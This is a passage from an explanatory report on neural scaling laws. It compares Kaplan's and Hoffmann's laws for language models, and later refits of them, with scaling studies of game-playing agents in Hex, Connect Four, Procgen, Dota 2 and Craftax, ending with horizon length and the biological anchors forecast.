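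These errors affected some model sizes more than others, so they changed the line's slope, and therefore the exponent, instead of just moving the line up or down. Hestness and colleagues had suggested in 2017 that better engineering lowers the line without changing its slope, but this holds only if the engineering is equally good at every model size.

### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

Suppose a laboratory increases its training budget from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP. For Hoffmann's law it is better to use corrected constants from Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published graph and refitted the formula:

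loss = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

For Kaplan's law, the calculation starts from the 4.7 billion parameters that Hoffmann and colleagues worked out for 10^21 FLOP.

| | Kaplan's law | Hoffmann's law, refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Best model size | 4.7 → 25 billion | 2.8 → 9.0 billion |
| Training tokens | 36 → 66 billion | 60 → 184 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 8 → 3 | 22 → 20 |
| Loss | 2.35 → 2.10 | 2.31 → 2.14 |

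The two losses come from different text and different tokens, so only changes within each column are meaningful. Under Kaplan's law, the loss falls by 11%, and it would fall by another 11% with the next tenfold increase. Under Hoffmann's law, it falls by 7% and then by 5%, because only the part above 1.82 can shrink. That part falls by a third each time, from 0.49 to 0.32 and then to 0.21.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10^21 FLOP each, one with 2.8 billion parameters and the other with 4.7 billion. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

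### What a falling loss leaves out

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and any given skill is irrelevant to most tokens, so a model could get much better at arithmetic with almost no change in the average. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide qualitative changes in what models can do, just as an economy's steady growth doesn't show which inventions produced it.

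A lower loss can improve performance unevenly across subjects. Chinchilla, which has a lower loss than Gopher, scored nine percentage points higher in high-school biology but five points lower in college mathematics, one of four subjects out of 57 in which it did worse.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. If they are right, a scaling law could accurately predict the next model's loss without predicting what the model will be able to do.

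Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tasks. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right, and that errors are independent. A model that gets 50% of tokens right then produces a correct answer 0.1% of the time. At 80% of tokens right, this rises to 11%, and at 95%, to 60%. Accuracy per token improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A measure that gave credit for partly correct answers would show a much smoother rise. The StarPilot scores described earlier have the same problem.

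The reply explains why many jumps are sharp, but it doesn't make them harmless or easy to forecast. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program needs the whole answer to be right, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Predicting that score requires a law for accuracy on the task, which the general loss doesn't provide. Some developers have fitted laws that link loss to a task score, but *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 papers on scaling laws, still lists forecasting the appearance of new abilities as an open question.

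### How well the laws hold up

Besiroglu and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula because the published constants didn't match the data. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 was enough to make the predictions inaccurate, and the fitting program had also stopped too early. The published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted formula gives about 20, with an exponent of 0.51 for model size, which is consistent with Hoffmann's other two methods.

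The early stop also made the result look far too certain. The original paper gave the exponent from this formula a range only 0.001 wide, which by Besiroglu's estimate would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data from the graph again and confirmed an exponent of about 0.50, but found a range about 0.045 wide. The finding that model and data should grow together still held. Checks like these are often impossible, since only 19 of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed came with analysis code.

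Fitting parabolas introduces a separate error. The valleys are not quite symmetrical, so the bottom of the parabola misses the true minimum. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, show that in an otherwise ideal experiment it misses by the same factor at every budget, which leaves the exponent correct but the coefficient wrong. With messier real data, which Meta had published for its Llama 3 models, they found that the parabola method recommended about 60% too much text for the largest model. This wasted 6.5% of the training compute, a fairly small loss for an error of that size.

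Extrapolating the loss itself is riskier. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs, fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the dataset. Poor optimization accounts for some of this spread, but on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

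The formula may also have the wrong shape. Hoffmann's version adds the penalties for model size and data separately, whereas in Kaplan's they interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, put the interaction back by raising the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power:

loss = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

With k = 1 this is Hoffmann's formula. On Meta's own set of training runs, the change cut the average error for much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7%. An error of 5% is serious here because a tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement of only about that size. On a second dataset, the error in the same test barely fell, from 2.5% to 2.3%, although predictions closer to the fitted runs improved on both datasets. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) goes further and recommends replacing the formula with a neural network fitted to the data, because Hoffmann's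 formula fits poorly by comparison and has no theoretical basis.

The exponent of about 0.5 is the firmest result to compare with games, at least within the range of compute that researchers have tested. The exact number of tokens per parameter is less certain. Videau and colleagues found that their formula and Hoffmann's differ on it by a factor of 100 at the largest compute budgets.

### Limited text and deliberately small models

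Growing the model and its data at the same rate requires a great deal of text. By Hoffmann's projections, a model with one trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion on 216 trillion. Both original laws assume that almost every token is new. A developer who runs short has to repeat text, and the model learns less from each repetition.

Researchers disagree about how to train a model when there isn't enough new text. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models that read the same text more times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) recommends larger models and fewer repetitions. Muennighoff's formula uses Hoffmann's published constants, and with those constants refitted in the 2026 paper, it also favors larger models and fewer repetitions.

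Most developers also have a reason to ignore the compute-optimal size, because it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model after training. In the example above, the best model for 10^22 FLOP had 9 billion parameters. By the same refitted formula, a model with 3 billion could reach the same loss if it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, about 390 per parameter. Training it would take about twice the compute, but each token it read or wrote in use would take a third as much. At two operations per parameter per token, the savings would equal the extra training compute after roughly 900 billion tokens of use, and a popular service can easily process more than that.

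Czech and colleagues report that developers now routinely overtrain small and medium models in this way, while the largest models often stay close to the compute-optimal size. Videau and colleagues found that Hoffmann's formula makes some of its largest errors for overtrained models, so the saving in this example is only approximate.

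## What laws appeared when game-playing agents were measured in the same way?

OpenAI Five took too much compute for Berner and colleagues to train even four variants, but small games take little enough to train hundreds. From 2021, researchers trained families of game-playing agents with different network sizes and amounts of compute, and looked for the best agent at each compute budget, as Kaplan and colleagues had done with text. Most of this work comes from four studies. All four found power laws over limited ranges, but each first had to choose how to measure performance.

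### Hex, from 3×3 to 9×9

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to join their own two sides with an unbroken chain wins. Jones chose Hex because the rules are the same on a board of any size, so he could make the game harder in small steps. Earlier scaling studies had varied the model but kept the problem fixed.

Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on seven board sizes, with networks ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. This took about 500 GPU-hours, equivalent to 20 minutes on the 1,536 GPUs that updated OpenAI Five at its peak. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and rated them by having them play each other, with 1,024 games per pair. The best agents were competitive with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

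On a graph of the best rating against the logarithm of compute, the line is flat at the level of random play, then climbs steadily, then flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, Jones's fit is

rating = 510 × log10(training compute) − 430 × board width − 4,400

where perfect play has a rating of zero. On the 9×9 board, 10^15 FLOP gives a rating of −620, which means winning about 3% of games against a perfect player. With 10^16 FLOP the rating is −110 and the agent wins about 35%. The line reaches zero at about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. On the 3×3 board it gets there with 1.4 × 10^11. Each step in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by 10^(430/510), or about seven.

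Jones then fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the results on the larger ones. The error started small and shrank exponentially as he added more small boards to the fit. This is a stronger prediction than extrapolating to more compute, because the larger board is a different and harder game.

Jones also noticed that a toy game behaves much like Hex. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time, the same win rate he gave for a Hex agent with twice its opponent's compute. He suggested that compute might give each Hex agent a pool of strategies, and that the agent that picks the better one wins.

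But the toy game has an exponent of exactly 1, while Jones's slope of about 500 points implies 1.25. The difference is small when one player has twice the compute, but when one has a hundred times as much, the other would win 1% of toy games and only 0.3% of Hex games. Jones accepted that the resemblance might be a coincidence.

The exponent is not known very precisely either. Jones worried that rock-paper-scissors patterns among his agents, which Elo cannot represent, might have produced his straight lines. So he rated every agent again, using only its games against one top agent. The lines were still straight, though noisier, but the slope rose to 600 points, corresponding to an exponent of 1.5.

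Jones saw no sudden jumps in the ratings as compute increased. He had not known beforehand whether there would be any, as there might be if agents suddenly discovered a key idea. He cautioned that the lack of jumps could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules. For these results, he kept the search at 64 positions per move, though he found separately that more search could replace some training. He did not fit a law for the best network size.

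### Connect Four and Pentago, and the best size of network

Neumann and Gros found the scaling law for network size. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five tokens and end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. A Connect Four player has at most 7 possible moves, and a Pentago player has up to 288. The networks had layers of 4 to 256 neurons. They trained each configuration six times from different random starting points, which produced 1,326 rated agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago.

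They compared strength with the number of parameters for networks trained until they had nearly stopped improving, and with training compute for the best agents available at each compute budget. They later added a third game, Oware, in which players move seeds between pits.

| Exponent | Connect Four | Pentago | Oware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing strength against parameters | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
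| Playing strength against compute | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Best network size against compute | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

In Connect Four, an agent with twice its opponent's parameters therefore wins 65% of games if both are fully trained. An agent with twice the compute wins 59%.

The last row follows from the other two. In Connect Four, strength grows as parameters to the power 0.88, and the best agents' strength grows as compute to the power 0.55. If both hold for the best agents, then

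parameters^0.88 ∝ compute^0.55, so parameters ∝ compute^(0.55/0.88).

This assumes that an agent stopped at the best moment has reached a fixed fraction of the strength it would eventually reach. Neumann and Gros checked the result by plotting the sizes of the best agents directly, and the predicted slope fitted well for Connect Four and Pentago. With ten times the compute, the best network is about 4.2 times larger and trains on about 2.4 times as many positions.

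The lines stop at perfect play, as in Hex. To check that this was the cause, the researchers compared their agents with a program that solves Connect Four exactly, and found that the ratings flattened where the agents came within 10 Elo points of it. Pentago has no such ready-made opponent, so they built one by giving their best agent ten times as much search and a four-terabyte database of solved positions. They also tested whether the laws held only among agents that had all learned in the same way. They made weaker opponents by adding varying amounts of randomness to the Connect Four solver, and ratings based only on games against these opponents gave nearly the same exponent for size.

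The exponents for Connect Four and Pentago are strikingly similar for two such different games, and Neumann and Gros suggested that whole classes of games might share exponents. In Jones's Hex experiments, however, strength grew with compute more than twice as steeply. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, although Jones had varied the depth of his networks and they had varied only the width.

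Oware is a more serious exception. The largest Oware networks played worse than medium-sized ones, which shouldn't happen if training works properly, since a larger network can represent everything that a smaller one can. Neumann and Gros suspected that the problem came from how their program described the board. It used counts of seeds for Oware, but only zeros and ones for the other two games. Large networks had failed in the same way on a toy problem with similar inputs, and Neumann and Gros fixed that failure by letting a new version of the network generate training games only if it could beat the old one. They did not report trying this on Oware. The Oware training runs were also too short to give reliable exponents.

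If the Connect Four law applies to Go and chess, DeepMind made AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero far too small, and networks up to a hundred times larger would have played better for the same training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, argued that language models such as Gopher were too large for their training compute. Applying the law to Go and chess is a long extrapolation from boards with a few dozen squares and a simpler type of network, though DeepMind's own training curves offer some support, since they have long tails in which the agents hardly improved. Smaller networks also have an advantage during play because they can examine more positions in the time allowed for a move.

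Neumann and Gros emphasized the existence of the power laws more than the values of the exponents. They had deliberately left most training settings at their defaults, and they noted that better tuning had changed Kaplan's exponents.

### Single-player games and intrinsic performance

Most reinforcement learning tasks used in research lack the natural rating that board games have, and their scores can rise unevenly because of how the game awards points. Hilton and colleagues wanted to measure the best model size in such games without having to trust the score.

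The experiments used StarPilot, CoinRun and FruitBot, three games from Procgen, a set of simple video games with computer-generated levels. They also used a one-on-one version of Dota 2 and a task in which the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns a point for naming it correctly, which made it possible to vary the horizon length. The Dota agents were LSTMs of seven sizes, the largest with 134 million parameters, trained on up to 83 billion moments of play.

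They converted each score into intrinsic performance, which is the least compute that a model of any size needs to reach that score. The learning curves were too noisy, and the model sizes too few, to measure this directly. So a program guessed the constants of the scaling law, found the conversion from score to compute that brought all the curves closest to it, and repeated this until the fit stopped improving. The only condition on the conversion was that a higher score could never count as less compute.

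The law itself is

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^(α_N) + (E_c / E)^(α_E)

where I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters, E is the number of interactions (one action and the game's response), and the rest are constants. For the best agents I = N × E by definition, in suitable units, and this removes some of the freedom in the formula. Once the data have fixed α_N, α_E and N_c, the other two constants follow.

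The formula can still be wrong about the relation between models of different sizes. If a network with 1.24 million parameters reaches some score on StarPilot's hard setting after 200 million interactions, then under the published constants a network half that size should need about 480 million interactions to reach the same score, and one twice that size about 130 million, whatever the score is. (The two alternatives use 21% and 27% more compute, so the original network was close to the best size.) If the smaller network needed a billion interactions instead, the formula would be wrong under any conversion of the score, because the same conversion has to work for every size.

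The curves fitted well in all the environments once Hilton and colleagues excluded the early part of training. The formula implies that the best model size is a power law in compute, a result that is not true by definition. The exponent ranged from 0.40 to 0.65 in the Procgen games when they varied network width, and it was 0.76 in Dota 2 and 0.66 to 0.80 in the digit task.

The formula also estimates that, in StarPilot, a network of unlimited size would match the final score of the largest real network after about half as many interactions. It would need 18 million interactions to reach an average score of around 20, which a person manages after a few games, although much of the difficulty for the network lies in learning to see.

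Because the law measures performance in compute, it cannot be used to forecast a new score. Compute can be converted only into scores that some agent has already reached. A laboratory could use the law to choose the size of its next model, but not to predict how well that model would play.

In two of the games, Hilton and colleagues found ordinary measures that did follow a power law. A CoinRun agent either reaches the coin or fails, so they measured the ratio of failures to successes. This ratio fell as compute to the power 0.40 on one difficulty setting and 0.48 on the other, so ten times the compute cuts it by a factor of 2.5 to 3. In Dota 2 they used TrueSkill, and each extra point took about 55% more compute. At the highest ratings the Dota agents fell behind this trend, perhaps because the family of models was nearing its limit. These two results are better evidence of a law for performance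 than the intrinsic measure provides, because the data could have contradicted them.

The exponents for model size are less certain. Hilton and colleagues took measurements at many compute budgets from each training run, using a single learning-rate schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues had criticised Kaplan for the same shortcut. Porian and colleagues later found that it mattered less than other errors, but those errors also came from settings that suited some model sizes better than others. Hilton and colleagues tuned the learning rate for Procgen at only one model size and adjusted it for the others by a rule of thumb, and in Dota they trained each size only once. They advised against drawing conclusions that depend on the precise values.

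### Forecasts for StarPilot and Craftax

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to forecast performance and check the forecasts. They trained agents on the games StarPilot and Craftax using A2C, a simple method in which a network both chooses actions and estimates future reward.

The researchers first tried 49 combinations of batch size and learning rate on each of four network sizes, at budgets between 10^14 and 10^17 FLOP. The best batch size grew as a power of compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. To test these rules, they fitted them to budgets up to 10^16 FLOP and used them to choose settings for 10^17. The chosen settings scored 32.0 in StarPilot, where the best combination scored 32.3, and 63.5 in Craftax, where the best scored 64.8.

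Then they followed Hoffmann's procedure. At each of five compute budgets from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, they trained networks of many sizes, ten times each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. They measured size by the number of operations a network performs on each frame, because the usual estimate from parameters doesn't suit networks that process images.

They rated performance with their single-player form of Elo, using 1,024 reserved levels. The players were the final agents from every run plus one that moved at random, whose rating they set to zero. The fitted law for StarPilot was

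rating = 241 × log10(training compute) − 3,186

and Craftax had a slope of 224. The forecasts came out as follows:

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the best model size | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Rating at 10^18 FLOP: forecast | 1,152 | 2,043 |
| Rating at 10^18 FLOP: achieved | 1,111 | 2,088 |
| Rating at 10^19 FLOP: forecast | 1,393 | 2,267 |
| Rating at 10^19 FLOP: achieved | 1,312 | 2,186 |

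At ten times the largest fitted budget, one forecast was about 40 points too high and the other about 40 points too low. The forecasts of the best model size were good too. The forecast size for StarPilot was 31% too large, but this lowered performance by only 8 points.

At a hundred times the largest fitted budget, both agents were rated about 80 points below the forecast. An agent with the forecast rating would win 61% of its comparisons with the one Zheng and colleagues got. Under their law, losing slightly more than half the compute would lower the rating by the same amount. The forecast is respectable for such a long extrapolation, but both errors are now in the same direction, and the law looks less accurate over the last tenfold increase in compute alone. From 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP, agents of the recommended size gained 210 points in StarPilot and 123 in Craftax. The Craftax gain was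 little more than half of what the law predicted.

The slope may be flattening, or the settings may have been wrong. The largest run used only one model size, with a batch size and learning rate extrapolated from budgets a hundred times smaller. Training models of different sizes at 10^19 FLOP could have distinguished between these explanations, but would have taken several times the compute.

The largest Craftax agent scored 54.0%, while the best previously published result was 20.6%. It had also played 135 billion frames, while the earlier agent had played 4 billion. The new record therefore shows what a simple algorithm, A2C, can do with far more play and well-chosen settings, but not that A2C is the better algorithm.

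StarPilot is the one game that two of these groups measured. Zheng and colleagues put the exponent for the best model size at 0.44. Hilton and colleagues had found values from 0.50 to 0.65, depending on the difficulty setting and on whether they made the networks wider or deeper. The groups used different algorithms and tuned them differently. Because the estimates for this one game vary so much, small differences between games are weak evidence that the games scale differently.

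### Where a smaller network overtook a larger one

In Craftax, Zheng and colleagues found a range of compute budgets where a bigger budget did not call for a bigger network, contrary to what every law so far implies. When they compared two networks of different sizes at small budgets, the larger played better with 10^14 FLOP, the smaller with 3 × 10^14, and the larger again by 10^15.

They traced this to how the game gives rewards. Agents earn rewards for defeating enemies and for entering the dungeon, which is the second level. On most levels the agent must defeat at least eight enemies before the way down opens, but on the first level it is open from the start, so fighting there is optional. Fighting is also easier to learn than entering the dungeon, because the entrance is in the middle of a mountain, surrounded by stone.

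Agents therefore learned to fight first. Later they discovered the dungeon, which was worth more, and stopped fighting on the way to it. A language model benefits from extra parameters because it has to keep what it knows while it learns more. These agents were replacing one skill with another and could reuse the same parameters. The larger network had no advantage while this was happening, and the smaller one saw more frames for the same compute.

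What the agents achieved fits this account. Up to 10^14 FLOP, agents of both sizes rarely entered the dungeon and were improving at combat. At 3 × 10^14 FLOP, they entered it and avoided fights. Zheng and colleagues connect the pattern to *ray interference*, Tom Schaul and colleagues' 2019 term for cases where learning from one source of reward suppresses learning from another. They call their explanation a conjecture and didn't test it by changing the rules, for instance by making first-level fights compulsory.

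Even if the explanation is wrong, the reversal matters because it would have misled anyone who chose a model size from the smallest runs. Jones had looked for this kind of irregularity in Hex and not found it. Zheng and colleagues left the results at 10^14 FLOP out of their Craftax fits for batch size and learning rate. Their fits for model size and rating begin at 10^15, where the reversal ends, so the straight line for Craftax is partly a result of where they started it.

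Zheng and colleagues conclude that a single law may not hold across all environments, and they argue against expecting one in an arbitrary environment. The rewards in Craftax interfered with each other only briefly, and the best model size then started growing again. In a game where agents repeatedly have to give up one source of reward for another, it might be hard to predict the results of large runs from small ones. Zheng and colleagues tested only A2C, and another learning algorithm might avoid the problem.

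### Value-based methods

A2C, PPO and AlphaZero all train a network to choose actions. Value-based methods train it to estimate how much reward will follow each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. These methods can learn from old data, so they need less new experience, but researchers have long considered them unpredictable at scale. In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this was true on simulated robots, which are not games but pose a similar learning problem.

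Reusing data had slowed OpenAI Five's learning. For value-based methods it is something to scale. Rybkin and colleagues kept the model size fixed and varied U, the number of updates to the network per new observation. The data needed to reach a given score followed

data needed = minimum + (b / U)^a

with a and b fitted to each task. More updates save data and, beyond a certain point, cost more compute. A developer with a slow or expensive simulator can use the formula to decide how much computation to spend on avoiding further play, and it predicted the data needed at values of U above those in the fit.

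Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, added a term for model size:

data needed = minimum + (b / U)^a + (c / N)^d

Like Hoffmann's formula, this one has a minimum value and adds a separate penalty for each shortage, but it predicts how much data is needed to reach a chosen score, whereas Hoffmann's predicts the loss. Its predictions were off by 18% on average for combinations of U and model size beyond those used in the fit.

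Fu and colleagues also found that small networks did badly with large batches, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found that the critical batch size for language models does not depend on model size. Fu and colleagues trace the difference to the source of the training targets. A value-based network learns partly from its own earlier estimates. If the network is small, those estimates are poor, and a larger batch makes the network fit them more exactly. When they trained a second network on a small network's estimates, the second network also did badly on new data, even if it was large.

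Both groups had the same difficulty with scores as Hilton and colleagues. Fu and colleagues describe the score as arbitrary and not smooth, and extrapolate along a total budget of compute and data instead. The best way to divide that budget followed power laws, but the exponents differed between tasks. Some robots benefited more from a larger network and others from more updates, so a developer has to run the small experiments on each new task to find out which helps more.

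## How closely do the two sets of laws match, and why?

Language models and game-playing agents follow laws of much the same form. In both fields, performance improves as a power law over a limited range, and the best model size grows as a power of compute. The constants agree less well:

| Task and study | Performance measure | Fitted law | Exponent of the best model size | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
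| Text, Kaplan and colleagues | Loss | loss ∝ compute^(−0.05) | 0.73 | None in the formula |
| Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss | loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β | 0.50 | E, the randomness of text |
| Hex, Jones | Elo rating | strength ∝ compute^1.3 | Not fitted | Perfect play |
| Connect Four and Pentago, Neumann and Gros | Elo rating | strength ∝ compute^0.55 | 0.62 and 0.63 | Perfect play |
| Three Procgen games, Hilton and colleagues | Intrinsic performance | Kaplan's formula, with intrinsic performance in place of loss | 0.40 to 0.65 | Best score that an agent has reached |
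| One-on-one Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues | Intrinsic performance | The same | 0.76 | Possibly a maximum rating |
| StarPilot and Craftax, Zheng and colleagues | Single-player Elo | strength ∝ compute^0.60 and compute^0.56 | 0.44 and 0.43 | None in the formula |

Nobody knows the maximum possible TrueSkill rating in Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues tried adding a maximum to their law in two ways. One version put it at 35 points and the other at 54.

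### Why the exponents for performance cannot be compared

Loss and Elo are both logarithmic, but researchers exponentiate only Elo, to get playing strength. This convention explains part of the gap between the scaling exponents, which are 0.05 for language and 0.55 for Connect Four.

The loss is also logarithmic, and can be converted to a probability. Under Kaplan's law, increasing compute from 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP lowers the loss from 2.35 to 2.10. This raises the typical probability that the model gives to the right token by a factor of e^0.25, or 1.28, which is an exponent of about 0.11. But Elo measures a whole game, not a single move, so perhaps the fair comparison is with a passage of text. For a passage of five tokens, the probability rises by a factor of 3.5 and the exponent is 0.54, almost the same as in Connect Four. For ten tokens, the exponent is 1.1, not far from Hex. These matches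 mean nothing, because there is no particular reason to choose five tokens, and choosing another length can give almost any exponent.

The exponents also depend on researchers' choices within each field. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, varied how randomly their Connect Four agents chose moves in rated games. This changed the exponent for strength against model size, although the networks stayed the same. For language models, *On the origin of neural scaling laws* fitted the losses of Pythia, a family of openly available models, with and without a constant for the randomness of text. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

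### Does the best model size always grow as the square root of compute?

The best model size is easier to compare between games and language because it isn't measured in Elo or loss, but researchers count size in different ways. If every network in a family uses each of its parameters equally often, counting operations instead of parameters changes only the scaling law's coefficient. The exponent changes when the counting method affects small and large models differently, as Kaplan's errors did.

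Embeddings show how large this effect can be. They represent each token in the vocabulary as a list of numbers, and they make up a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports experiments with transformers of only two layers, in which leaving embeddings out of the parameter count raised the exponent for the best model size from about 0.5 to 0.74, almost exactly what Kaplan and colleagues had found.

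That correction is one reason to suspect that other exponents would also move towards 0.5 if they were measured better. Hilton and colleagues suggest that the exponent may be about 0.5 in every domain, and that researchers would find this if they used the best training settings and repeated their runs often enough. They cite Hoffmann's result and a 2021 theory of scaling by Yasaman Bahri and colleagues. For the exponent to be 0.5 in every domain, α and β in Hoffmann's formula would always have to be equal, so that adding parameters reduced one part of the error at the same rate as adding data reduced the other.

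Some of the game results fit this idea. Hilton and colleagues' method resembles Kaplan's more than Hoffmann's, so their exponent of 0.76 for Dota 2 may be too high for similar reasons. When they made the Procgen networks deeper instead of wider, the exponents ranged from 0.50 to 0.63. The average over all twelve Procgen experiments is 0.51. Part of the spread also comes from the performance measure used in the fit. When they refitted the same CoinRun training runs using the ratio of failures to successes instead of intrinsic performance, the exponent rose from 0.46 to 0.53 on the easy setting and from 0.43 to 0.48 on the hard one.

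A single bias cannot explain all of the results, though. The same general method gave 0.40 in one version of FruitBot and 0.80 in one version of the digit task. Lowering every value enough to bring Dota 2 down to 0.5 would put FruitBot far below 0.5. For every task to have the same true value, the errors would have to differ from task to task by just the amount that the results do.

Zheng and colleagues came closer to the careful measurement the conjecture requires, because they trained separate agents for each compute budget. Their exponents were still below 0.5. Both of their forecasts of the best size at 10^18 FLOP were too large, though the Craftax forecast was only 3% too large. If the best size had been growing with an exponent of 0.5, the forecasts would have been too small.

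Even this is not decisive. Over the hundredfold range of compute they fitted, exponents of 0.44 and 0.5 give best model sizes that differ by a factor of only 1.3. An error of that size is hard to rule out because it barely affects performance, as their StarPilot forecast showed.

Results from language models are stronger evidence against a universal exponent of 0.5. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* includes preliminary results with a different rule for setting the initial parameters and learning rates as a network gets wider. With that rule, the exponent for ordinary text was about 0.42. For artificial text in which each token depended only on the one before, the exponent for model size was little more than half the exponent for data, or roughly 0.35. If the training method and the type of text can change the exponent this much, there is no obvious reason to expect the same exponent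 for every game.

Hilton and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive. The strict conjecture is probably false, but a looser version is well supported, namely that model size and data should grow together in both fields. The exact exponent matters for long extrapolations. If compute grows a millionfold, the best model becomes about 440 times larger with an exponent of 0.44, 1,000 times larger with 0.5, and 36,000 times larger with 0.76.

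### Why the best game models are smaller

Hilton and colleagues found that, for equal compute, the best game model is usually far smaller than the best language model. The figures below follow from their fitted constants. The language model sizes come from a version of Hoffmann's law, extended to compute budgets smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output.

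| Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Best size: task | Best size: language | Operations per forward pass: task | Operations per forward pass: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming digits, immediate reward | 9 × 10^15 | 10 million | 8 million | 49 million | 17 million |
| StarPilot, hard setting | 7 × 10^17 | 1.2 million | 76 million | 110 million | 150 million |
| One-on-one Dota 2 | 3 × 10^18 | 2.1 million | 160 million | 4 million | 320 million |

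Counting operations instead of parameters almost eliminates the StarPilot gap. StarPilot networks apply the same parameters at many places in an image, so each parameter takes part in about 46 multiplications per forward pass, compared with about one in a language model. Zheng and colleagues' results support this. At 10^18 FLOP, their best StarPilot network used about 370 million operations per frame of training, and the best language model for that budget would use about 550 million per token. Their best Craftax network, however, used only 27 million.

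The best language model is about 75 times larger than the Dota 2 agents, whether one counts parameters or operations. The two counts give the same result because the agents were LSTMs, which use each parameter about once per step.

These budgets also leave out the compute needed to run the game. Hilton and colleagues worked out how the best model size changes when that compute is included, and found that it is usually inefficient to train a model that takes much less compute to run than its simulator. The best model size for a slow simulator is therefore larger than the table suggests.

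The coefficients differ most between two reinforcement learning tasks, Dota 2 and naming digits with immediate reward. Their exponents are similar, at 0.76 and 0.80, but a network of a given size needs about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 to make the best use of compute. Coefficients also vary outside reinforcement learning, but by less. Tom Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a model needs about 20 times as much training on small images as on text.

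### Horizon length as an explanation

Hilton and colleagues suggest that game-playing agents need more training because games have longer horizons. When a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the learning algorithm cannot identify that action, so it gives some credit to all the earlier actions, including those that made no difference. This adds noise to each update, and the agent needs more experience to average it out.

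They tested this idea on the digit task, where each answer earns its reward at once and has no effect on the next digit. They set the algorithm to credit each answer with the rewards for later answers as well, over a horizon of about h steps. This made learning harder without changing the task. In simplified form, they derived

noise = inherent noise + credit noise × (h + 1/h − 2)

where noise means the variance of the updates. With a horizon of 1, the expression in brackets is zero. With 16 it is 14, and with 256 it is 254, so for long horizons it grows almost in proportion to h. A batch twice as large compensates for twice the noise. The number of samples needed should therefore be a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon.

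To check this, Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits a network had to see before it named 99% of them correctly, at horizons from 1 to 256. Plotted against the horizon, the counts fell close to a straight line, as predicted, although the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks.

Once the second amount is much larger than the first, doubling the horizon doubles the compute at which a given model size is best. This changes the law's coefficient but not its exponent, which is the difference between Dota 2 and the digit task.

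However, the effect in the digit task was small. According to the fitted equations, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 256 steps only about quadrupled the compute for which a network of half a million parameters is best. If the compute kept rising at that rate, explaining a factor of 2,000 would require a horizon of well over 100,000 steps, several times the number of decisions in a full game of Dota 2. This estimate is rough, because the larger networks had trained too little at the longest horizons. Still, delayed reward alone probably doesn't explain the gap. A Dota agent also has to explore to find out what earns rewards, which the digit task doesn't require.

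### What this means for the biological anchors forecast

A well-known forecast of AI progress depended on the same constants. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers might be able to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She used the human brain as a "biological anchor" to estimate how many parameters such a model would need, and used scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to train it.

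The amount of training data depended on what Cotra called the effective horizon length, which covers the delay before a reward and other obstacles to learning, such as rare or noisy rewards. She defined it so that the data needed grows in proportion to it. For a model of fixed size, a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times as much compute. Cotra considered horizons from seconds to years, so uncertainty about this quantity alone could change the compute estimate by many orders of magnitude.

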